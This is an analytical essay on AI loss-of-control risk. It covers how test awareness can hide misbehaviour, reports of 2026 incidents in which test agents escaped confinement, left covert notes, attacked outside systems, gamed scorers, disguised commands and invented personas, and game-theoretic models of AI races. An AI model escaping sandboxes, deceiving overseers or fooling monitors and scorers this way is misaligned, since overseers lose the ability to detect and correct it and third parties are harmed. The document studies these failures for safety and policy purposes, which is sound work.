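Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

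A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. To find cases where it did act on it, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), compares the results. The judge found such an influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post reasonably objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

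The missing estimate matters a great deal for the sandbox results, because the model may misbehave much more often than the recorded rate when awareness does not affect it. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaves only in runs that awareness does not affect. If awareness affects 43% of runs, a recorded rate of 3.1% means that the model misbehaves in 5.4% of the rest. If awareness affects 96% of runs, the model misbehaves in 78% of the rest. These percentages come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 really behaves.

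As models get better at recognizing tests, their test results could hide a sharp threshold in the loss of control. The models in the table below are invented, and they too misbehave only when they don't detect signs of a test.

| Model | Runs in which it suspects a test | Misbehaviour when it suspects nothing | Misbehaviour the test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| Newer model | 96% | 30% | 1.2% |
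| Newer model after a sudden change | 96% | 90% | 3.6% |

The newer model is three times as dangerous as the older one when it does not detect that it is being tested, but it scores better on the test. Its recorded rate of dangerous behavior is below the older model's even after the sudden change. An AI waiting to make a treacherous turn would have a reason to behave this way.

Test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, however. In July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people during a security test. In AISI's study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. Suspecting a test may have made it more willing to attack. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.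 Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement.

### An experiment that could find a threshold

To separate those explanations, researchers would have to vary capability while holding training constant. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in both, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability. A better experiment would test a series of models trained the same way, at closely spaced levels of capability. It would need several models on each side of any apparent break, because a jump and a steep slope look the same with only two points.

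The researchers would also need to vary whether a model believes it is being watched while keeping the task the same. If models at every level of capability behaved much the same whether or not they believed they were watched, a low rate of misbehaviour would be much more reassuring. If the difference suddenly widened, that would suggest a threshold that ordinary tests could miss. AISI has begun to make tests more realistic by simulating models doing safety research inside an AI company, where sabotage could make later models less safe.

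Ruling out rare misbehaviour requires very large experiments. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 runs without misbehaviour. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, researchers need 750,000 runs to get 30,000 in which it does not. Records of real use could help, since models have less reason to suspect a test there, but they show only what monitors can detect. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception of overseers.

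A test that finds no problem would be stronger evidence if the same methods could find a problem that researchers had planted. Researchers could train a model to hide a harmful aim, then ask a separate team to find it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, drawing on experience with deliberately adversarial training. But it lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

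The experiment would have to be repeated with stronger and weaker monitoring, because the point at which a model can defeat its overseers depends on the overseers as well as the model. Even then, it could find a threshold only within the range of models tested. In the invented example with the overseer rated 1,000, the decline began at a capability of 1,200, so no number of extra runs below that level would have revealed it.

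## Incidents and warning signs: would a loss of control announce itself?

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked outsiders' computer systems without being told to. People regained control each time, and the harm was small. But signs of misbehaviour were in the logs for days, weeks or months before anyone acted on them, so the incidents are evidence of how people notice danger as well as how AI behaves.

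### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident started at OpenAI, which had set agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents discovered they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. The first note dates from 12 May, and two weeks later an agent used the same server to reach the internet. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the notes, and the company resumed its tests of hacking skill. By 8 July the agents had a new place to leave notes. Three days later they were running their own commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

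Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some agents refused to take part. Those that joined were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool OpenAI's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had found each answer.

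OpenAI had run these tests without the monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and without the instructions and filters in its public products. In later experiments, the setup from its public chatbot could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The agents took a limited amount of private data. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says Hugging Face had to mount an emergency response but suffered no major damage.

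Anthropic (2026) found four incidents in its own records, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other systems in January, after failing to abort its task.

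Anthropic first concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. It later withdrew this explanation. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

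AISI deliberately connected its own test to the internet so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because agents left accounts and instructions that later agents reused. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to vouch for it, and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless when somebody challenged it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several cases came close to causing some.

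Faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to conclude, wrongly, that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

| Tests run by | Internet access | Earliest known misbehaviour | When staff recognised it | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got round the block | 12 May | 19 July, though one team saw signs in late May | Some private data taken |
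| Anthropic | Left on by mistake | January | July for three incidents, August for the January one | Intrusions, data copied, records deleted |
| AISI | On deliberately | 25 July | 28 July | None |

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping these cases together because the technical failures were different. In his view, their common feature was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

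All of these are deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. They are weak evidence about ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. They are better evidence about the inside of AI laboratories, where new models may run with fewer safeguards and automated research would take place. Outsiders see only some of what happens there. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt third parties than ones they contain themselves.

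### What would come first

How much warning people would get depends on how control is lost. The table compares four cases.

| Case | First sign | Likely notice | How the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual harm | More small failures, and organisations that can't work without AI | Years | Wider use and better reporting also raise the count |
| Threshold with measurable precursors | AI manages part of what it would need to defeat its overseers | Months, perhaps longer | Nobody knows how far away the threshold is |
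| Threshold without precursors | The loss of control itself | None | A clean record looks like safety |
| AI that hides its abilities | Inconsistent results, altered logs, skills that surface after a little extra training | Possibly long, if somebody looks | Test results can improve as the danger grows |

The number of incidents can rise even as each agent becomes less likely to cause one. If companies run ten times as many agents as last year and report five times as many incidents, each agent is half as likely to cause trouble. A developer could truthfully cite the lower rate, and a regulator the higher total. The total matters more for gradual loss of control, because it measures the burden on the people who have to fix the problems.

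If a weaker form of a dangerous skill appears first, the length of the warning depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose tests first detect the skill at a quarter of the critical level, leaving two doublings. At METR's current doubling time for software tasks, about 3.6 months, the warning would last roughly seven months. If automated research cut the doubling time to two weeks, it would last four weeks.

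Whether people see warning signs before a threshold can depend on what they measure. If an AI has to get past ten safeguards in a row to escape, counting escapes will give no warning, but testing each safeguard separately will show the AI getting close.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a precursor, since the agents escaped confinement, cooperated in large numbers and gained control of other people's machines. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover. The agents were also pursuing a test score, whereas a takeover would require much longer-lasting aims.

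The incidents also hint at what a hidden danger might look like. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands. The disguises were small in scale and aimed at the automated scorer, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts. The three investigators had far too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident, to analyse them. According to Platformer, the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested new monitors on its old transcripts. Monitors that looked for sabotage in written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

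### What quiet years are worth

Gradual harm should produce incidents along the way, so several years without a serious one would be good evidence against it. But those years would be almost no evidence about whether there is a threshold that nobody can see, because the period before such a threshold would also pass without serious incidents.

The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Suppose an observer initially considers gradual harm, an unseen threshold and no serious danger equally likely. Suppose also that gradual harm would bring a 30% chance of a serious incident each year, and that the other two hypotheses would bring no incidents unless AI reached the threshold. The probability of five years without a serious incident is then 0.7^5, or 17%, if harm is gradual,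 and 100% under the other two hypotheses if AI has not reached the threshold.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After five quiet years | The same, if only 40% of incidents become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual harm | 33% | 8% | 21% |
| Unseen threshold | 33% | 46% | 40% |
| No serious danger | 33% | 46% | 40% |

The observer is right to feel somewhat safer, since the chance of any serious danger has fallen from 67% to 54%. But an unseen threshold is now more likely than before, and still exactly as likely as no danger. The last column is more realistic for a foreign government, which learns only of incidents that a company discloses or a victim notices.

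Quiet years rule out thresholds at capability levels AI has already passed, unless some AI is waiting for a better moment to act. They are stronger evidence if AI improved a great deal during them, because five quiet years without a stronger model would provide very little evidence about stronger models.

There were AI incidents in the summer of 2026, but they are evidence for gradual harm only to the extent that they were less likely under the alternatives. Badly configured tests would cause accidents even if AI posed no serious danger. If the chance of such incidents in a given year is 30% with gradual harm and 20% otherwise, one year with incidents raises the probability of gradual harm only from 33% to 43%.

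### Smoke and fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people shouldn't expect a clear signal. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. People don't want to look panicky, so they glance at the others, who are also trying to look calm.

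Yudkowsky argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) would have no fire alarm. Smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. Signs that such AI was close would be more like the smoke, because people could always argue about what they meant. Experts' estimates of how far away it was would not help much either. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits for general agreement before preparing will start too late.

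The essay is about when such AI will arrive, but the reasoning also applies to losing control of it. The opposing expectation is that small failures will come first and that people will learn from them, as they did with aircraft. This assumes that weak or clumsy systems will fail before dangerous ones succeed, and that people will respond. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post written after the Hugging Face attack, describes an earlier belief that extinction was unlikely because politicians would crush the companies once the danger became real. That belief relied on the second assumption. The post still predicts that politicians will act this way, but reports that society was "mostly not waking up".

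The incidents support the claim about AI only for reckless systems. Agents that would do almost anything to finish a task failed early and left traces. An AI patient enough to wait would have left none, so the incidents are not evidence that it would also fail early.

These incidents fit Yudkowsky's account of smoke rather well. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new, and that the interesting question is why this one made an impression. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* relays media reports that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach. Even afterwards, people could disagree about what the incidents meant. AISI said that its own test design had partly enabled what happened, and Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Yudkowsky's account does not fit what OpenAI's staff did in the spring.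 One team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed. An alarm might have prevented this failure to pass on information, but embarrassment was not the cause.

Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that nothing would ever make alarm respectable, has held up less well. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and within two months the heads of rival companies had publicly called for a slowdown. Something close to a fire alarm seems to have gone off, at least among AI developers, though whether anyone will act on it is a separate question.

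### A method borrowed from military intelligence

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) proposed watching for loss of control the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack. During the Cold War, American analysts listed things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving forces or stockpiling equipment. Each item on such a list is called an indicator, and evidence that the enemy is doing it is called an indication. Governments can decide in advance how they will respond to each combination of indications, so that they don't have to start arguing about it during a crisis.

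IST lists seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims while appearing to comply
- manipulation, especially of vulnerable users
- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
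- drift, where good behaviour gradually decays in use

The warning levels depend mainly on where the signs appear. At Level 1, they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across real uses. Level 4 requires widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work.

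An early trial of the method came in April, when *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) matched Anthropic's published findings about Claude Mythos Preview to the indicators. Versions of the model had searched for login details, tried to hide what they had done and shut down more jobs than they had been told to. Much the same behaviour occurred against real targets in July. This is encouraging, but the indicators are so broad that almost any later misbehaviour would have matched them.

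The levels are harder to use than the indicators. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds five of the seven indicators in the summer's incidents and rates the incidents at Level 2. Yet they also had several features from its own description of Level 4, including three or more indicators together, concealment and measurable harm. The missing feature was widespread trouble in products that customers use. A scale that gives so much weight to commercial use will tend to rate a laboratory accident as mild, even though the most capable models are in the laboratory first. If full automation of AI research is the danger point, the serious signs may all appear before there is any product.

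Military analysts can also check their indicators against past wars. Nobody has a past loss of control to learn from, so nobody knows how often the signs occur without one. Suppose the chance of losing control in a given year is 2%, the signs would appear in 90% of the years when it happens, and they also appear in 30% of harmless years. Seeing them then raises the probability to

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 6%.

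The warning triples the risk estimate, but it is still a false alarm 94% of the time. IST argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority, so by its standard the warning would be worth heeding. But a government would probably want a more reliable warning before halting its leading AI project while a rival carried on.

IST names three limits of the method. Control could be lost in a way that nobody has thought to list, dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and AI may act faster than people can respond. These limits matter most if there is a sharp threshold, and the method is better suited to the gradual loss of control that IST expects. Rival states would also find it harder to monitor each other's AI than each other's tanks, which satellites can photograph, because the evidence about AI is in companies' private logs.

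### Whether a warning shot would change conduct

A warning shot is useful only if somebody changes course because of it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that competitors would not change course. In Tan's model of a race already under way, a catastrophe ruins both sides whoever causes it, so fear of it gives neither side a reason to let the other go first. A smaller disaster may convince everyone that the danger is real, but the winner would still take everything, so both sides keep racing.

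Events since the summer seem at first to contradict this. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI agreed within a day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, lists the Hugging Face attack first among the causes. He also mentions a report on attempts to misuse Claude for biological weapons research, and the growing number of scientists giving warnings.

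But asking everyone to slow down requires little sacrifice, and a competitor in Tan's race might do it. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the September statements.

OpenAI's pause is better evidence, because it was costly and OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals. But it may still fit Tan's model, since the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems and another such incident would hurt OpenAI far more than its competitors. Tan accepts that developers slow down when the losses fall on them alone, and proposes legal liability for that reason. The theory would be harder to defend if a company or state gave up a lead because of an accident at someone else's laboratory.

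Tan's conclusion also depends on second place being worth nothing. That hasn't been true of AI companies so far, since several have stayed within months of one another and kept attracting customers. We can therefore infer little from their restraint about how two governments would behave if each believed the loser would be at the winner's mercy. The early political response in Washington has been mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from a Democrat and a Republican who justify it partly by the Hugging Face attack. He also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who wants guardrails but says America needs to win the AI race.

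A warning's effect also depends on what it shows. An accident that convinced both governments that the winner could not control what it had built would make winning less attractive and move them towards an assurance game. The Hugging Face attack was more ambiguous. It showed that developers could lose track of their own agents for weeks, and also that those agents could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and break into another company within days. A defence ministry could reasonably see such agents as a danger to avoid or as a weapon to acquire before its rival does.

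## Game models: how the shape of the risk changes what rivals do

Two states could agree on the total danger of building superintelligence and still behave very differently depending on which stages of development carry that danger. A government usually decides whether to take the next step, not whether to build superintelligence or give it up for good, and it weighs the risk of that step against the lead it might gain.

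### The same danger in twenty steps or one

An invented example shows how much the shape of the risk can matter. Two states are level, and each can hold its position or advance by one step. If they stay level, each gets 50. If only one advances, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. A catastrophe leaves both with −1,000. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the most advanced system, so a state doesn't add to it by catching up with its rival.

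If a step carries a 0.5% risk, a state that takes it alone can expect a payoff of 0.995 × 60 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 54.7. The table gives one state's expected payoffs at that risk and at 9.5%.

| Risk of the step | This state's choice | Rival holds | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Hold | 50 | 34.8 |
| 0.5% | Advance | 54.7 | 44.8 |
| 9.5% | Hold | 50 | −59 |
| 9.5% | Advance | −41 | −50 |

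When each step carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, advancing gives each state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both advance, are level again, and face the same choice. After 20 such steps, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%, and each state's expected payoff is about −50, compared with 50 if both had stayed where they were.

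Now suppose the same 9.5% risk falls entirely on one known step. The states still race through the safe steps. At the dangerous one, each state does best to match its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, which makes this an assurance game. Restraint is the better choice if the rival has more than about a 9% chance of showing restraint too.

The game changes when a state no longer gains by advancing alone. If *h* is the risk of a step, advancing alone yields 60 − 1,060*h*, which is more than 50 only if *h* is below 0.94%. The same total danger therefore produces a race if it is divided into eleven or more equal steps, and makes restraint stable if it is divided into ten or fewer.

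### A threshold that nobody can locate

A state can believe in a sharp threshold without knowing where it is. Suppose both states think there is a 9.5% chance that one of the next 20 steps is fatal, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. If *q* is the total risk, *n* is the number of steps, and the states have survived all the steps before step *k*, the risk of step *k* is

(*q*/*n*) / (1 − (*k* − 1)*q*/*n*).

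This comes to 0.48% at the first step and 0.52% at the last. Both figures are well below 0.94%, so the states advance every time, just as they would if the risk were smooth. For the decision about the next step, an unknown threshold and a gradual risk are practically the same thing. (Experiments in which groups try to stay short of a threshold have tested whether real people respond to uncertainty in this way.)

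Partial knowledge could change this. If research narrowed the threshold's possible location from 20 steps to the next ten, the first of those steps would carry a 0.95% risk, just enough to make restraint stable. Rough measurements of a threshold's location could therefore help diplomats even without identifying which step to avoid.

Both states would have to believe the measurements, though. If one was sure that the next step carried the whole 9.5% risk while the other still believed the risk was spread over 20 steps, the second would advance. The first would then do better to follow it over the threshold, despite knowing the danger, because its payoff would be −50, compared with −59 for staying behind.

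The states also need to mean the same thing by "catastrophe". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. Members suggested conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity first to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so widely because the members had different scenarios in mind. In the example, a state that expected a catastrophe to leave it with 0 instead of −1,000 would cross the 9.5% threshold alone, because it would expect 54 from crossing and 50 from holding.

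### What the example leaves out

The states in the example look only one step ahead. A state that foresaw the other 19 steps would compare −50 with 50, and would hold if it thought its restraint would keep the rival from starting. The example also leaves out repeated bargaining, in which states could punish a rival that advanced or sign a treaty covering all 20 steps.

Another assumption is that a lead is worth 10 points however small the step. At a risk of 0.5%, advancing alone is worthwhile only if the lead is worth at least 5.3 points. If dividing a large step into 20 also divided the lead, each step would gain only half a point, and both states would hold. Gradual risk therefore encourages racing only where small leads are valuable. Small leads are often valuable to companies, since customers can switch to a slightly better model, but a slightly better model may not help an army much.

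Crossing a threshold might also bring a larger prize. If being the only state to cross were worth more than about 161 instead of 60, the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, even with the 9.5% risk concentrated at one known point. This matters because Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, expect the full automation of AI research to bring both the greatest danger and the decisive advantage.

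*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops the assumption that players look only one step ahead. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. When the firms are level with each other, both pause unless their AI is too far ahead of safety research, in which case both race. So rivals that keep responding to each other can still hold back when the risk is gradual.

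The firms in the model race where the danger is greatest, plausibly because the pause needed there would take too long. If safety research advanced by half a unit a year, firms one unit ahead of it would have to wait two years for it to catch up, and firms ten units ahead would have to wait 20. In the model, faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint. The results suggest that rivals who put off an agreement until the danger is obvious may no longer want one.

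### Racing by cutting corners

In the first well-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk of disaster falls smoothly as safety rises. The model has *n* teams, each with a random level of skill between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful team gets 1, a disaster gives everyone 0, and a team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

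If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 20%. With only two teams, the chance of disaster falls to zero even at maximum enmity, because dropping precautions no longer improves a team's chances of winning enough to be worth the risk.

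In this model, the risk rises smoothly as teams drop precautions, and a threshold in capability would have no effect. One assumption also makes the model pessimistic. A team loses no more in a disaster than the prize it could have won, and at maximum enmity a disaster is no worse for it than a rival's success. That might be true of a failed product, but it is an odd assumption about human extinction, and later models dropped it.

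### When fear of the technology outweighs fear of the rival

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, let the danger outweigh the prize. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. As soon as either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

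(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in an assurance game if *c* is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, it equals 20. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 would exactly balance it.

Abraham and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so their model has a single threshold. A second version also covers the period before that threshold. The countries settle on a pace, and each year there is some chance that the technology arrives. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from AI.

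With the same prizes and a cost of 15, a country that accelerates alone gains a net 5 points when the technology arrives. Suppose restraint earns it 1 point a year more than accelerating alone, perhaps because it avoids the waste of a crash programme. Restraint is then stable only while the annual chance of arrival is below about 17%. If the cost is 25 instead, and accelerating alone earns the extra point each year, restraint is stable only when that chance is above about 17%. A rising chance of arrival therefore undermines cooperation between countries that mostly want the prize and strengthens it between countries that mostly fear the technology. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, the technology may already be close enough for this to matter.

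*The Manhattan Trap* also arrives at an assurance game, but by a different route. Its payoffs are illustrative, and its main contribution is the argument for them. A state that races alone has to survive three dangers in turn: an attack by a rival that expects to lose, loss of control over the system, and the domestic power the system would give whoever ran it. The paper accepts the racers' premise that a superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, and points out that a state that lost control of one would face the same threat. The rapid leap in capability needed for such a military advantage also makes control most likely to fail.

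This is a good reply to anyone who expects an easy victory. It shows that the prize and the danger would probably arrive together, but not which would be larger. In the worked example, a prize of 161 would still have given a state reason to cross the threshold. The third danger may also matter less than the paper assumes, because the leaders who decide whether to race might expect to hold the new power themselves.

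Adding a shared danger has a similar effect in other models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate.

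### Four worlds and a 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a game where two states each choose to pause or race. Racing gives up some safety for speed. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. The model also includes the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, and how uncertain the route to superintelligence is.

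These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each does best by matching the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The thresholds below follow from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
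|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values of *C*, the states are in the Trust world. Even in the most competitive case, each state pauses without any agreement once a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If that is right, a state that took extinction seriously would pause even without a treaty.

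Subversion requires a large gap between the leader and the laggard. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike, the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and *C* is 3. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. China could respond this way to a unilateral pause by the United States if it were some way behind and less worried about losing control.

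The 15% is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But those surveys were about advanced AI in general, whereas the 15% is supposed to be the extra risk of racing compared with pausing. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a state can pause and still win the race with no risk, so "pausing" is closer to very careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title.

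The size of the risk matters here too, but less than in the worked example. If racing carried a 1% risk instead of 15%, the first row of the table would change to 3.8 and 4.2. A state that would lose 3 in a catastrophe would race at 1% but might well hold back at 15%. A state that would lose 10 would pause in both cases. Dividing the danger into small steps wouldn't lead that state to race, because in these formulas the gain in speed shrinks along with the risk, whereas in the worked example the value of a lead stayed at 10.

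### The suicide region

In Tan's model of a race already under way, no catastrophe is large enough to stop it. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both states lose *D*. The follower's share of the prize, *S*, is close to zero.

Payoff from deploying first = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

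Payoff from coming second = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines, so it cancels. A state prefers to go first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But deploying is better for it than nobody deploying only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which grows with *D*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because in it each state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off.

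For example, suppose deployment costs 10 and is 90% likely to be safe, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe costs 1,000. Each state will deploy once the prize exceeds 11, though a prize below 122 doesn't justify the risk. If a catastrophe costs 10,000, each state will still deploy once the prize exceeds 11, but a prize below 1,122 doesn't justify the risk.

The cancellation holds because Tan compares going first with having a rival go first at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. This leaves out a third possibility, in which neither deploys yet. But in the same model, the chance of safe deployment rises with time spent on safety research. If it reached 90% after five years, it would be about 94% after six. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 for each state, a year's joint delay would reduce each state's expected loss by about 37. Neither can get that benefit by waiting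 alone, because each assumes the other would deploy in the meantime.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. A state or company could forfeit a deposit if it deployed an uncertified system. Closing the region completely would require a deposit of 2*D*, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if *D* is the damage from global ruin. Sharing the prize would also close the region, but in the example the loser would need 48% of it. A smaller share would still raise the point at which states deploy.

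Whether to focus on the prize or on the harm to others may depend on how high the risk is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates the share of effort AI companies would put into research if one of these two incentives to race were missing. If full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the share would be 0.33% without the contest for the prize and 3.1% if companies took account of the danger to everyone else, so the contest would be the main cause of the race. At a 25% chance, the shares are 5.2% and 3.1%, so the neglected harm matters more on average. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is only 5–10%, though the question was less specific.

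### Does one side's restraint lower the risk?

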